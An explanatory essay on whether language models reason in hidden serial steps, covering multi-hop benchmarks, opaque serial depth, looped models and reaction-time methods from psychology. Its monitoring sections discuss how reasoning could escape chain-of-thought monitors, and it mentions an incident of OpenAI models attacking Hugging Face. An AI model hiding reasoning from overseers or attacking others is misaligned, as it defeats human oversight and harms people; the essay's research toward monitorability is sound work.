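# Inferring Hidden Serial Reasoning from the Depth at Which Answers Emerge

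## What a language model can work out between two visible words

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a capable model immediately continues with "Yoko Ono". The answer depends on two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. A person who hadn't memorized the answer would think of Lennon first and then of his wife. The model may also have identified Lennon first, without writing his name, in the computation between "is" and "Yoko", or it may have reached the answer another way.

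Interpretability researchers try to settle such cases by examining the model's internal computations. A language model processes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, and researchers have methods for translating the numbers at each layer into words. If "John Lennon" becomes readable at an early layer and "Yoko Ono" only at a later one, the order suggests that the model took two reasoning steps and that the second built on the first. Whether this inference is sound depends on how layers work and what else could produce the same order.

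The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which uses 82,020 questions of this type built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They are multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts together, in this case two. The paper calls "Imagine" the source entity, Yoko Ono the target entity, and Lennon, the intermediate answer that appears in neither the question nor the reply, the bridge entity.

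### Layers and tokens

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. It turns each input token into a vector, a list of 1,152 numbers, and sends the vectors through 26 layers. These dimensions come from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026).

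Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets a token's vector take in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "Imagine" can reflect the words "performer of" before it. The second is a small feed-forward network that processes each vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

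After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token. Each run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. The model appends that token to the text and starts the next pass. Nearly all leading language models use this design, which is called the transformer.

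We can picture the computation as a grid, with tokens as columns from left to right in reading order and layers as rows from bottom to top. Each cell holds the residual stream of one token after one layer. Information moves up a column because each layer works on what the layer below produced. Attention also moves information to the right, and every such move takes it up a row, because the attention part of layer 10 reads what the earlier columns held after layer 9. Information never moves to the left, and it never moves down within the grid. A result that forms at token *t* and layer *l* can therefore affect token *t′* at layer *l′* only if *t′* ≥ *t* and *l′* > *l*.

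The column for "Imagine" can draw on all the earlier words, "The spouse of the performer of", so the model can identify Lennon there. If he emerges in layer 9, layers 10 to 26 can use the result to find his spouse, either in the same column or in the next one, above the word "is". If he emerges only in layer 24, two layers remain, and the result comes too late to reach the weights that store marriages if those are in layer 15. Biran and colleagues suspected that this causes many of the failures in which a model gets each fact right separately but gets the chain wrong.

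Writing down the intermediate answer removes the difficulty. If the model first produces "John Lennon", those tokens enter at the bottom of new columns, and every layer is available again for the next step. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a transformer has no other channel from a higher layer to a lower one. This channel is narrow. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, put a token at about 15 bits and a typical hidden vector, with 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, at 40,960 bits. Extra text that carries no intermediate result allows more parallel computation but no more serial steps.

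### Serial steps, parallel steps and shortcuts

The number of layers in a transformer limits only its serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers is mostly parallel work. It takes seven additions, but a person with enough helpers can finish in three rounds by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. Following a trail of eight people, each of whom has only the address of the next, is serial work and takes eight rounds however many helpers join in. A transformer does a huge amount of parallel work, across all columns and all the numbers in each vector, but has only its layers for serial work.

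The number of facts a question requires is a poor guide to the number of serial steps. To decide whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than Big Ben, a model can look up both heights in the same layer and then compare them once it has both. The question about Lennon also requires two facts, but the second lookup cannot start until the first has finished.

A procedure that runs one step at a time can sometimes be computed in parallel instead. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally carries an internal state from each token to the next. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a mathematically equivalent calculation processes all the tokens in parallel and needs only a little more depth than a single step. Transformers can also solve some problems in fewer layers than the number of steps the problems appear to require.

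Hidden serial reasoning means two or more computation steps, each using the result of the one before, with no intermediate result in the text. A correct answer without written steps doesn't prove that a model reasoned this way. A model asked to name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" could answer Yoko Ono because its training text linked her directly to the song, or because she is a famous spouse. A route to the right answer that skips the intermediate step, in this case identifying John Lennon, is called a shortcut.

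Biran and colleagues tried to screen out shortcuts by testing two versions of each question with part removed. A model that still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" was probably guessing a popular name. One that gave the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is" was probably linking the song directly to the spouse. The screening removed between a tenth and a seventh of the questions, depending on the model. It misses a subtler shortcut, which Biran and colleagues raise themselves. A model might treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and go from song to spouse in one lookup. Such a model would fail on both incomplete questions and so pass the screening, without ever computing Lennon.

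### Why people who monitor models care

Companies oversee their models partly by monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before answering. A monitor, usually another AI system, checks this text for signs of misconduct. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. On hard tasks, a model has to think out loud because the task needs more serial steps than its layers provide, and the text serves as working memory. On easier tasks, a model may tend to think out loud even though it doesn't have to.

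The argument from necessity is much stronger than the argument from tendency, because it follows from the shape of the grid, whereas training can remove a tendency. It still has two gaps. First, people may not be able to understand the text that a model needs as working memory, although models have so far mostly used words as people ordinarily do. Second, a harmful plan that takes only a few steps may fit between two tokens, and the chain of thought can then look innocent. The argument therefore depends on how much reasoning a model can do between two tokens.

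In September 2026 this became a matter of public dispute. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) described reports that OpenAI's new model Astra runs part of its stack of layers repeatedly for each token, a technique called recurrent depth or looping. Some safety experts whom Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow until no one could read their models' reasoning. One of them, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, recalled that investigators had relied largely on chains of thought to piece together a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face.

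According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether looping contributed to the decline is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues quote a reassurance from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Judging that claim requires a definition of depth.

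### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is the obvious start, but engineers draw the boundaries of a layer in different places, and one layer can contain more successive operations than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a cleaner measure from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require. A circuit breaks a calculation down into gates. Each gate performs one elementary operation: it adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or it applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The depth of a neural network that computes the function *f* is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

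depth(*f*) = minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

The definition allows only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this limit the measure would be useless, because a huge lookup table of every possible input and its answer could replace any network at modest depth. With one processor per gate, a circuit's running time is proportional to its depth, no matter how many gates run at once, so depth measures serial work and ignores parallel work.

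*Opaque* serial depth also depends on the analyst's judgement of which points in the computation people can interpret. For an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens. The analyst finds the longest chain of serial steps between them, restarting the count at each written token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, for a depth of 2. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2), and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies its four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products in pairs (2), for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9, although the network performs 47 operations.

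The same counting method can be applied to a real model, Gemma 3 1B. Of its 26 layers, 22 restrict attention to a window of 512 tokens, and each of these adds 169 to the depth. The other four attend to the whole text, and each adds 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading tokens in and out adds 48, for a total depth of 4,490. The largest model in the family, Gemma 3 27B, has 62 layers and a depth of 11,662. The depth per layer is similar in the two models, at 173 and 188.

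These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one operation. Sheffield and colleagues, at the research organisation Redwood Research, allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several small operations can count as one. Under that rule, the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Bounds can be compared only when they use the same counting rule. Pachocki gives a ratio to another model, which is the right form for a comparison, but does not say how OpenAI counted. Under their rule, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth closely follows the number of layers across open models and has grown slowly in recent years. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

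### What loops and wordless thoughts change

In a standard transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens and vectors of *D* numbers, the bound grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*). Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the figure for Gemma 3 1B. Other designs allow new paths through the grid. A classical recurrent network passes a state directly from each token to the next, which allows steps to the right that use up no layers. Its bound grows with (*L* + *T*) log *D*, so a long text can contain a long chain of hidden steps.

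A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, count effective layers for such models, so Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs its 48 layers four times, has an effective depth of 192. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online essay from September 2026, argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that looped models are systematically less monitorable than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. But looping makes depth easy to add. In one variant, early and late loops share stored attention data, and according to Sheffield and colleagues, its depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

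The largest change comes from continuous thoughts. Coconut, an experimental method from Meta, feeds the final hidden vector back into the first layer in place of a token, so information can return from the last layer to the first without passing through words. If no one can interpret these vectors, a thousand such thoughts multiply the opaque depth by a thousand.

For DiffusionGemma, the bound on hidden serial depth depends heavily on whether the model's intermediate vectors count as readable. This Google model drafts a whole block of text and revises it in up to 48 rounds, passing both tokens and vectors from round to round. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound of 608,016 if the vectors are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If the vectors are readable, the bound is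 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's figure. Engels and colleagues then cut each vector down to the eight most likely tokens at its position and saw no loss on their benchmarks. This is good evidence for the lower bound, though many of those tokens were hard to interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not count the residual stream of an ordinary transformer as readable, because training never pushes it to resemble human language.

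### A ceiling, and only a ceiling

All of these figures are upper bounds, for two reasons. Each is the depth of one circuit that performs the computation, and a shallower one may exist. More importantly, some of a network's depth can have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, is unusually deep under the rules of Sheffield and colleagues, but about 12,200 of its depth comes from a repetitive procedure that rescales 16 numbers at a time and contains no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

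Two models with identical bounds can also differ in how much reasoning they leave unwritten. Engineers can train a model to do several steps of its chain of thought in a single forward pass, which removes those steps from the text without changing the model's depth. The length of the text is no better a measure of unwritten reasoning. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which each written token summarizes several consecutive steps, so a short text can accompany a long computation.

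A bound can support the claim that a task is too long for a model to do without written steps, but only with an estimate of how many elementary operations one step of reasoning takes. Neither Brown-Cohen and colleagues nor Sheffield and colleagues give one. How much of the available depth models actually use has to be measured, most simply by their accuracy on questions they must answer without written steps. The bound cannot show how a model reaches the answer "Yoko Ono", because a depth of 4,490 is ample for two lookups in a row but is also consistent with a single memorised link from the song to the spouse.

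## How well models answer multi-step questions without writing any steps

The easiest evidence to collect is the share of multi-hop questions a model answers correctly without writing anything first. The tester tells the model to reply with only the answer and checks that it produced no reasoning text. A low score means little unless the model can state each fact separately, since even a model that reasons well will fail if it is missing one fact. Shortcuts can also produce a high score without multi-step reasoning, and they are much harder to rule out than missing facts.

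### Filtering out shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. A model may get this right without working out the year, either by linking Johansson directly to the United States or by guessing a popular answer. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

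Their own dataset, SOCRATES, starts from pairs of well-known Wikidata facts that people rarely combine in writing. They dropped pairs whose first and last entities have another obvious connection, which excludes the Johansson question because the United States is also her country of birth. They also dropped questions in which a name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does for the United States.

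The main filter was applied to the roughly 100,000 questions that were left. Yang and colleagues removed every question whose starting entity and answer, under any of their known names, occur in the same document. AI companies mostly keep their training data secret, so they searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead. After this, 7,232 questions remained. These collections can lack documents that a model did see, but the strong results persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the check to the whole web through Google Search. To limit guessing, they also excluded questions that a model might get right without the starting entity.

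They then tested 41 models, counting only questions whose two halves a model could answer separately. The best models got about 80% right when the bridge was a country, as in "What is the national anthem of the country where this university is?" They got about 5% right when the bridge was a year, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year this person was born?" When the models could write out their steps, they scored much higher, with little difference between types of bridge. Larger models were only slightly better than small ones at answering directly.

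The reason for the gap between countries and years is not settled. Yang and colleagues found internal traces of the bridge entity more often in the types of question that models answered well, which suggests that the first lookup often fails when the bridge entity is a year. They also cite a proof that chaining is harder for relations like those that run through years, but it covers only single-layer transformers. The 80% may also overstate how well models chain facts, because recognising a famous university may already retrieve its country, leaving only one real lookup.

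Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the dataset's 7,232 questions and countries in only 166, because the filter removed most of the others. An average over the whole dataset would therefore mostly reflect the score for years, and the 80% score for countries is based on a small set of questions.

### Invented facts

Because a search through documents can always miss one, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts instead in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned (further trained) four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 chains of this kind. For 450 chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn what the task required. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 phrasings. The models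 then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

All four models learned the single facts and could generally answer the two-hop questions if they wrote down the spouse first. Without that step, they scored no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also measured the probability assigned to the correct city, since it might rise even when the model gives a wrong answer. The correct cities received no more probability than answers shuffled at random among the questions.

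The storage order that Biran and colleagues suspected, with Hay's birthplace in lower layers than Russ's marriage, seems unlikely to explain the models' failure. If facts were scattered at random, they would lie in the right order about half the time, and the models should have got about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed at chance. Adding a training signal that pushed the vector at layer 10 towards the spouse's name didn't help either.

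The same models succeeded when both invented facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. More surprisingly, they also succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. After learning that "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language.

This design rules out the shortcuts that affect SOCRATES. Kevin is fictional and is connected to Python's creator only through Python. No document links the two directly, so the model cannot have memorised the link. A model that guessed a famous programmer would give the same name for every invented person, whatever language that person liked.

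Success in this setting is very strong evidence that the model combined two facts, but weaker evidence that it combined them between the question and the answer. Balesni and colleagues consider it definitive evidence of latent reasoning, but fine-tuning on the sentence about Kevin might attach to his name some of what the model already associates with Python, including its creator. Part of the combining would then have happened during training.

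The Kevin result shows that language models can chain some facts without writing any steps, even though they score at chance on two invented facts. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning seem to be harder to combine than facts a model has met in many contexts. Models do succeed when the two invented facts share a document, so a model may also do well on a question about real facts because its training text once presented both together. The SOCRATES filter happens to cover this case, because a document that states both facts also names the starting entity and the answer.

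### Longer chains of real facts

By January 2026, the best models could chain real facts much more reliably, even when the intermediate answer was a number. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model must first find 86 and then radon. Other questions start from an element's atomic number or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives, then use that number to pick out a state by the order in which it joined the Union, or a prize-winner by the year, counted from 1900. A third step can be to find the state's motto or the winner's year of birth.

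Numbers make good bridges because they connect otherwise unrelated subjects. Few documents, for example, mention both Tesla's death and radon. The questions also have so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because Google provides no way to turn off the model's reasoning. The test used a workaround and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

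Opus 4 answered 31% of two-hop questions correctly, and 52% when the facts were better known. Its successor, Opus 4.5, answered all three-hop questions and more than three-quarters of four-hop questions correctly when the prompt repeated the question and included a table for each hop. The tables meant that the model did not have to retrieve any facts from its weights. Much of the difficulty in longer chains therefore seems to come from retrieval, and a low score on four-hop questions does not mean that the model has too few layers for four dependent steps.

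Models were also better at adding several such numbers, which they can look up in parallel, than at chaining as many hops.

### What filler tokens add

The scores of 60% and 31% were achieved with the help of filler tokens, which are tokens without relevant content added after the question (here, the numbers from 1 to 300). Without them, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 46% on two hops and from 34% to 18% on three. Opus 4 fell from 31% to 17% on two hops and from 7% to 5% on three. Repeating the question several times works about as well as adding filler tokens.

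Counting to 300 adds no information about Tesla or radon, so the benefit must come from the extra computation. Each filler token adds a column to the grid of tokens and layers. The model can use these columns to try a lookup in several places at once, or to gather partial results scattered across the question's columns. Repeating the question also lets the model process its early words with the later ones already in view. In "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", the vector for "spouse" cannot contain anything about the song on the first reading, because the song comes later, but it can on the second, because the whole question now precedes it.

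Neither method adds layers, so if a bridge entity emerges in layer 50 of a 60-layer transformer, only ten layers remain for the next lookup. The tester wrote the tokens in advance, so the model can't use them to carry an intermediate answer back to the first layer, as it can with a chain of thought.

The effect has persisted in newer models, though not on every task. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 points, from 77%. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was about 4 points. On a set of numerical questions about scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

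Looping adds rows instead. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka expects the same effect from making a model larger. Sheffield and colleagues say that the opaque serial depth of one looped variant grows with the number of tokens. In that variant, filler could add serial steps as well as parallel ones.

### Star graphs

Questions about real facts test both memory and chaining. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a task that doesn't require remembering facts. They gave models a star graph, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central node, and named the node at the end of one branch. The model had to name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the connections between the end and the start. With five branches, a random guess is right a fifth of the time.

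Xu and colleagues count one step per node on the branch, so a three-node branch counts as three steps, although only two links separate its first and last nodes. They credit a model with a given depth if its accuracy is detectably above chance for at least one branch count, so a model that "reaches seven steps" may still get many seven-step graphs wrong.

A small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch solved problems of up to three steps, and adding layers didn't raise that limit. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune, reached five steps from instructions alone and seven with worked examples in the prompt. Graph size didn't explain the failures, since models failed on a six-step graph with only 13 nodes but easily solved larger graphs with shorter branches.

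These limits concern what a model can discover in training more than what it can carry out. The models trained on graphs of a single depth and learned only from whether the final answer was right, so a model that got four steps of a six-step trace right received no credit for them. Models that trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models that had trained on shorter branches could extend their strategy to eight. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the trace, it solved twenty steps after only 20 training updates. They also cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), whose small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs and learned at least 15 steps in one forward pass.

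The fine-tuned models got no further than five steps when trained only on final answers, with no strategy given. Later in 2026, Ashuach and colleagues trained models to handle at least five times as many steps.

The wrong answers of the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B are better evidence of step-by-step tracing than its accuracy alone. When it failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct branch other than the first node. A model that was guessing would have named the first node of a wrong branch. This model had apparently traced back from the end of the correct branch and stopped too soon.

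Even so, a model may not need seven sequential steps to solve a seven-step star graph. It can find the node two links ahead of every node on a branch at once, then use those results to find the nodes four links ahead, and then eight. Three rounds cover eight links, just as three rounds of adding in pairs can sum eight numbers. Solving the task requires connecting the two ends of the branch, but the number of rounds depends on the method the model learned.

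### GPT-6 Astra

Xu and colleagues doubted that the limitation would disappear abruptly in the strongest models. The newest measurements, from September 2026, show a large jump. Subramani asked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 questions of his own at least 20 times each, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any reply. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. He roughly estimates that Astra can handle chains of four to five hops that include somewhat obscure facts, compared with two to three for Sol.

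One group of questions shows how accuracy falls as a chain grows. The shortest version starts from Belgrade. The model has to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and give the element with that atomic number. The longer versions replace Belgrade with a description that the model must resolve first.

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
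|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Adding the last link, a well-known fact, cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. This drop is consistent with each hop using up some limited resource, such as layers. But 20 or 50 attempts at the same question measure how consistently a model answers that question, and are weak evidence of how well it would answer similar ones. Subramani describes the study as unsystematic, but he wrote the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

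Subramani suggests looping may explain the jump, because a looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. If a bridge entity emerges near the top of the stack in one loop, the following loop could carry it to the layers that store the next fact. The explanation is plausible but untested, and it assumes the reports about Astra's design are correct.

In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops. The paper also estimates Astra's overall time horizon, which is how long a task must take people before the model's success rate falls to half. Without a chain of thought, Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this result is much less certain. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the paper adds ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumes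 that Astra would score zero on them. For the short-answer tasks, this assumption alone lowers the estimate from 150 minutes to 19.

The time a person takes to solve a problem is also a poor measure of hidden steps. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions that Astra gets wrong. A mathematics problem that takes a person half an hour may allow more parallel work or be easier to recognise as a familiar pattern. A model can therefore solve such a problem even if it fails on a chain of facts that a person could work through much faster.

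### What a right answer leaves open

Suppose a model passes every check and answers "Yoko Ono". It may have identified Lennon in layer 9 and then looked up his wife in layer 15. It may instead have retrieved Lennon from the song and, in parallel, famous couples from the word "spouse", then matched the two in a later layer. Or it may have already combined the facts during training, as it might have for Kevin and the creator of Python. Only the first route consists of two lookups where the second depends on the first. All three routes combine the same facts and produce the same answer, so accuracy cannot show when the model combined them or in what order.

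## How psychologists infer stages of thought from reaction times

Psychologists faced the same problem with people long before language models existed. A right answer doesn't show how a person reached it, and for most of the discipline's history no one could observe the steps in between, but researchers could measure how long the answer took. Pachella (1973), in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, argues that duration is the only property of a mental event that psychologists can study directly while it happens. They devised methods for dividing a reaction time into successive stages. Inferring reasoning steps from layers follows the same logic and shares most of the known weaknesses.

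### Donders's subtraction method

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders published the first of these methods in 1868. It compares three tasks. In a simple reaction, a person presses a key whenever a light comes on. In a go/no-go reaction, the light may be red or green, and the person presses the key only for red. In a choice reaction, the person presses the left key for red and the right key for green.

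Suppose the average times are 220 ms for the simple task, 270 ms for the go/no-go task and 350 ms for the choice task (invented figures). The go/no-go task requires everything the simple task does, plus telling the colours apart, so telling them apart takes 270 − 220 = 50 ms. The choice task also requires selecting a key, which takes 350 − 270 = 80 ms. *Timing the Brain* (Posner, 2005) describes Donders making these two subtractions.

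The arithmetic works only if adding a stage leaves all the other stages unchanged. The American psychologist Saul Sternberg named this assumption pure insertion. It can easily fail, because someone who has to choose between two keys may prepare each finger less fully and so press more slowly. If the slower press accounts for 30 ms of the difference, selecting a key takes only 50 ms, and a researcher could not detect the error from the two averages.

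Experiments by Howard Egeth and his colleagues show the risk. People judged whether two letters were the same or different. Some had a key for each answer, while others had a single key and pressed it only for "same" or only for "different". If pure insertion holds, the single-key version should remove only the choice of key. In a 1971 experiment with upright and upside-down letters, the two versions gave very similar patterns of results, and people responded considerably faster in the single-key version. In a 1972 experiment with a somewhat different letter task, the patterns were very different. Pachella suggests that people who respond only to "same" may start looking for sameness, which changes the comparison itself. No one can tell in advance for which tasks pure insertion will hold.

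Subtraction also requires researchers to list the stages before the experiment begins. In a 1970 study, Eriksen, Pollack and Montague found that people took longer to start naming a three-syllable word than a one-syllable word. The delay could have come from reading the word or from preparing to say it. When people read the word first and then waited for a light before saying it, the difference disappeared, so the researchers attributed the delay to reading. Pachella objects that this design assumes that reading and speaking are separate processes.

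Repeating the subtraction partly tests whether adding a step leaves the others unchanged. Sternberg had people memorise a short list of characters and then decide whether a test character was on it. If they compared it with one item at a time, and each comparison left the others unchanged, adding a third item to the list should increase response time as much as adding a fourth. Response times did rise in a nearly straight line as the list grew.

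### Additive factors

Sternberg introduced his own method in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). The researcher keeps the task the same and makes individual stages slower or faster, rather than adding or removing stages.

In this method, a stage takes the result of the previous stage, transforms it, and passes on its own result only when it has finished. The time a stage takes must not affect what it passes on. For example, a blurred "7" may take longer to recognise than a sharp one, but the later stages must receive the same 7 in both cases.

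Suppose that one factor affects only stage *a* and another affects only stage *b*, and that each factor has an easy level (1) and a hard level (2). If *c* is the time for everything else, the mean reaction time for level *i* of the first factor and level *j* of the second is

T*ij* = *a*i + *b*j + *c*

The interaction contrast measures whether the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Here everything cancels:

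T11 − T12 − T21 + T22 = (*a*1 + *b*1) − (*a*1 + *b*2) − (*a*2 + *b*1) + (*a*2 + *b*2) = 0

For example, people might decide whether a number is larger or smaller than 45. The researcher varies how the number is written and how far it is from 45. The following mean times, in milliseconds, are invented:

| | Far from 45 | Close to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Written in digits | 500 | 540 |
| Written as a word | 570 | 610 |

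Numbers close to 45 take 40 ms longer in both rows, and numbers written as words take 70 ms longer in both columns. The contrast is 500 − 540 − 570 + 610 = 0, so the two factors are additive. If close numbers written as words took 650 ms, the contrast would be 40, and closeness would add twice as much time for words as for digits. By Sternberg's reasoning, the two factors would then affect at least one stage in common.

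The result holds for means even if the durations of the two stages are correlated, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. But it depends on the scale, and taking logarithms of the four additive times in the table would make the contrast slightly negative. Pachella notes that rescaling can create or remove many interactions, but that researchers have no reason to rescale time because they are interested in the duration itself.

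Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, value the method because it predicts an interaction of exactly zero, whereas many psychological hypotheses predict only a direction. They also show that averaging across people can hide an interaction. They simulated four people with 400 reaction times per condition. An analysis of the group average nearly always detected an interaction if all four people had one, but the detection rate fell to about 30% if some of them had none. Analysing each person separately detected the interaction more than 90% of the time in those who had it.

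### Number comparison

The additive-factors method has worked well for number comparison. In an early study that Posner describes, Stanislas Dehaene asked people whether a number was above or below five. He varied the notation, the distance from five and the hand used to respond, and the three effects on reaction time were additive. Scalp recordings of electrical activity also showed a different location and timing for each factor.

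In *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, Sigman and Dehaene (2005) had people compare numbers with 45 and respond with either one tap or two. In an experiment that combined all levels of the three factors, each factor slowed people down and no interaction was statistically significant. This fits a sequence of recognising the number, comparing it with 45 and responding, although a test can miss a small interaction.

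The spread of the reaction times offered further evidence. A second tap added 249 ms to the mean but only about 1 ms to the standard deviation, well within the margin of error. Closeness to 45 added only 41 ms to the mean but 19 ms to the standard deviation. Sigman and Dehaene had predicted this difference because, in their model, the comparison gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so its duration varies a lot, while the other stages take a fairly constant time.

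Psychologists can't infer the order of the stages from additivity alone. To find the order, Sigman and Dehaene added a second task, judging whether a tone was high or low. They assumed that people can do most parts of two tasks at once but can make only one decision at a time. If the tone comes shortly after the number, the decision about the tone has to wait for the decision about the number. Anything that delays the number decision should then also delay the response to the tone, but a delay after the number decision should not.

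When the number came first, writing it as a word delayed the response to the tone by 87 ms, and using a number close to 45 delayed it by 100 ms. Requiring a second tap lengthened the response to the number by 175 ms but had no significant effect on the response to the tone. When the tone came first and the number followed shortly after, closeness to 45 and the second tap both slowed the response to the number. Writing the number as a word did not, because the extra reading time fell within a period when the number decision had to wait anyway. When the gap between the tasks was long, the decision did not have to wait, and words slowed the response by 68 ms.

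The results indicate that notation affects processing before the decision, distance affects the decision itself, and the number of taps affects processing after it. The model did not predict that people would respond more slowly to whichever task came first, and Sigman and Dehaene had to add about 150 ms to explain this. The case for three successive stages is still strong, because it rests on additivity, the spread of the reaction times and the interference between tasks.

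### How parallel processing can look serial

*Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) explains why the straight line in Sternberg's memory experiment doesn't show that people search a list one item at a time. A parallel search can produce the same line if its total capacity is limited.

Suppose one comparison at full capacity takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 40 ms. Its chance of finishing in the next instant is then the same however long it has been running, and its rate of finishing is *v* = 1/40 per millisecond. A serial search of *n* items, one comparison after another, takes 40*n* ms on average.

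Now suppose that all the comparisons start together and share the capacity equally. While *k* of them are still running, each finishes at the rate *v*/*k*. The rate at which any one of them finishes is the sum of these, *k* × *v*/*k* = *v*, so the average wait for the next one to finish is 1/*v* = 40 ms. The remaining comparisons then take over its share of the capacity, and the same calculation applies with one fewer. The average time to finish all *n* comparisons is therefore

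1/*v* + 1/*v* + … + 1/*v* = *n*/*v* = 40*n* ms

Both searches take 120 ms on average for three items and 160 ms for four. If the serial comparison times are also exponentially distributed, the two searches have the same distribution of total times, because each total is a sum of *n* independent waits with the same distribution. The two models therefore can't be distinguished from total search times, however much data is collected.

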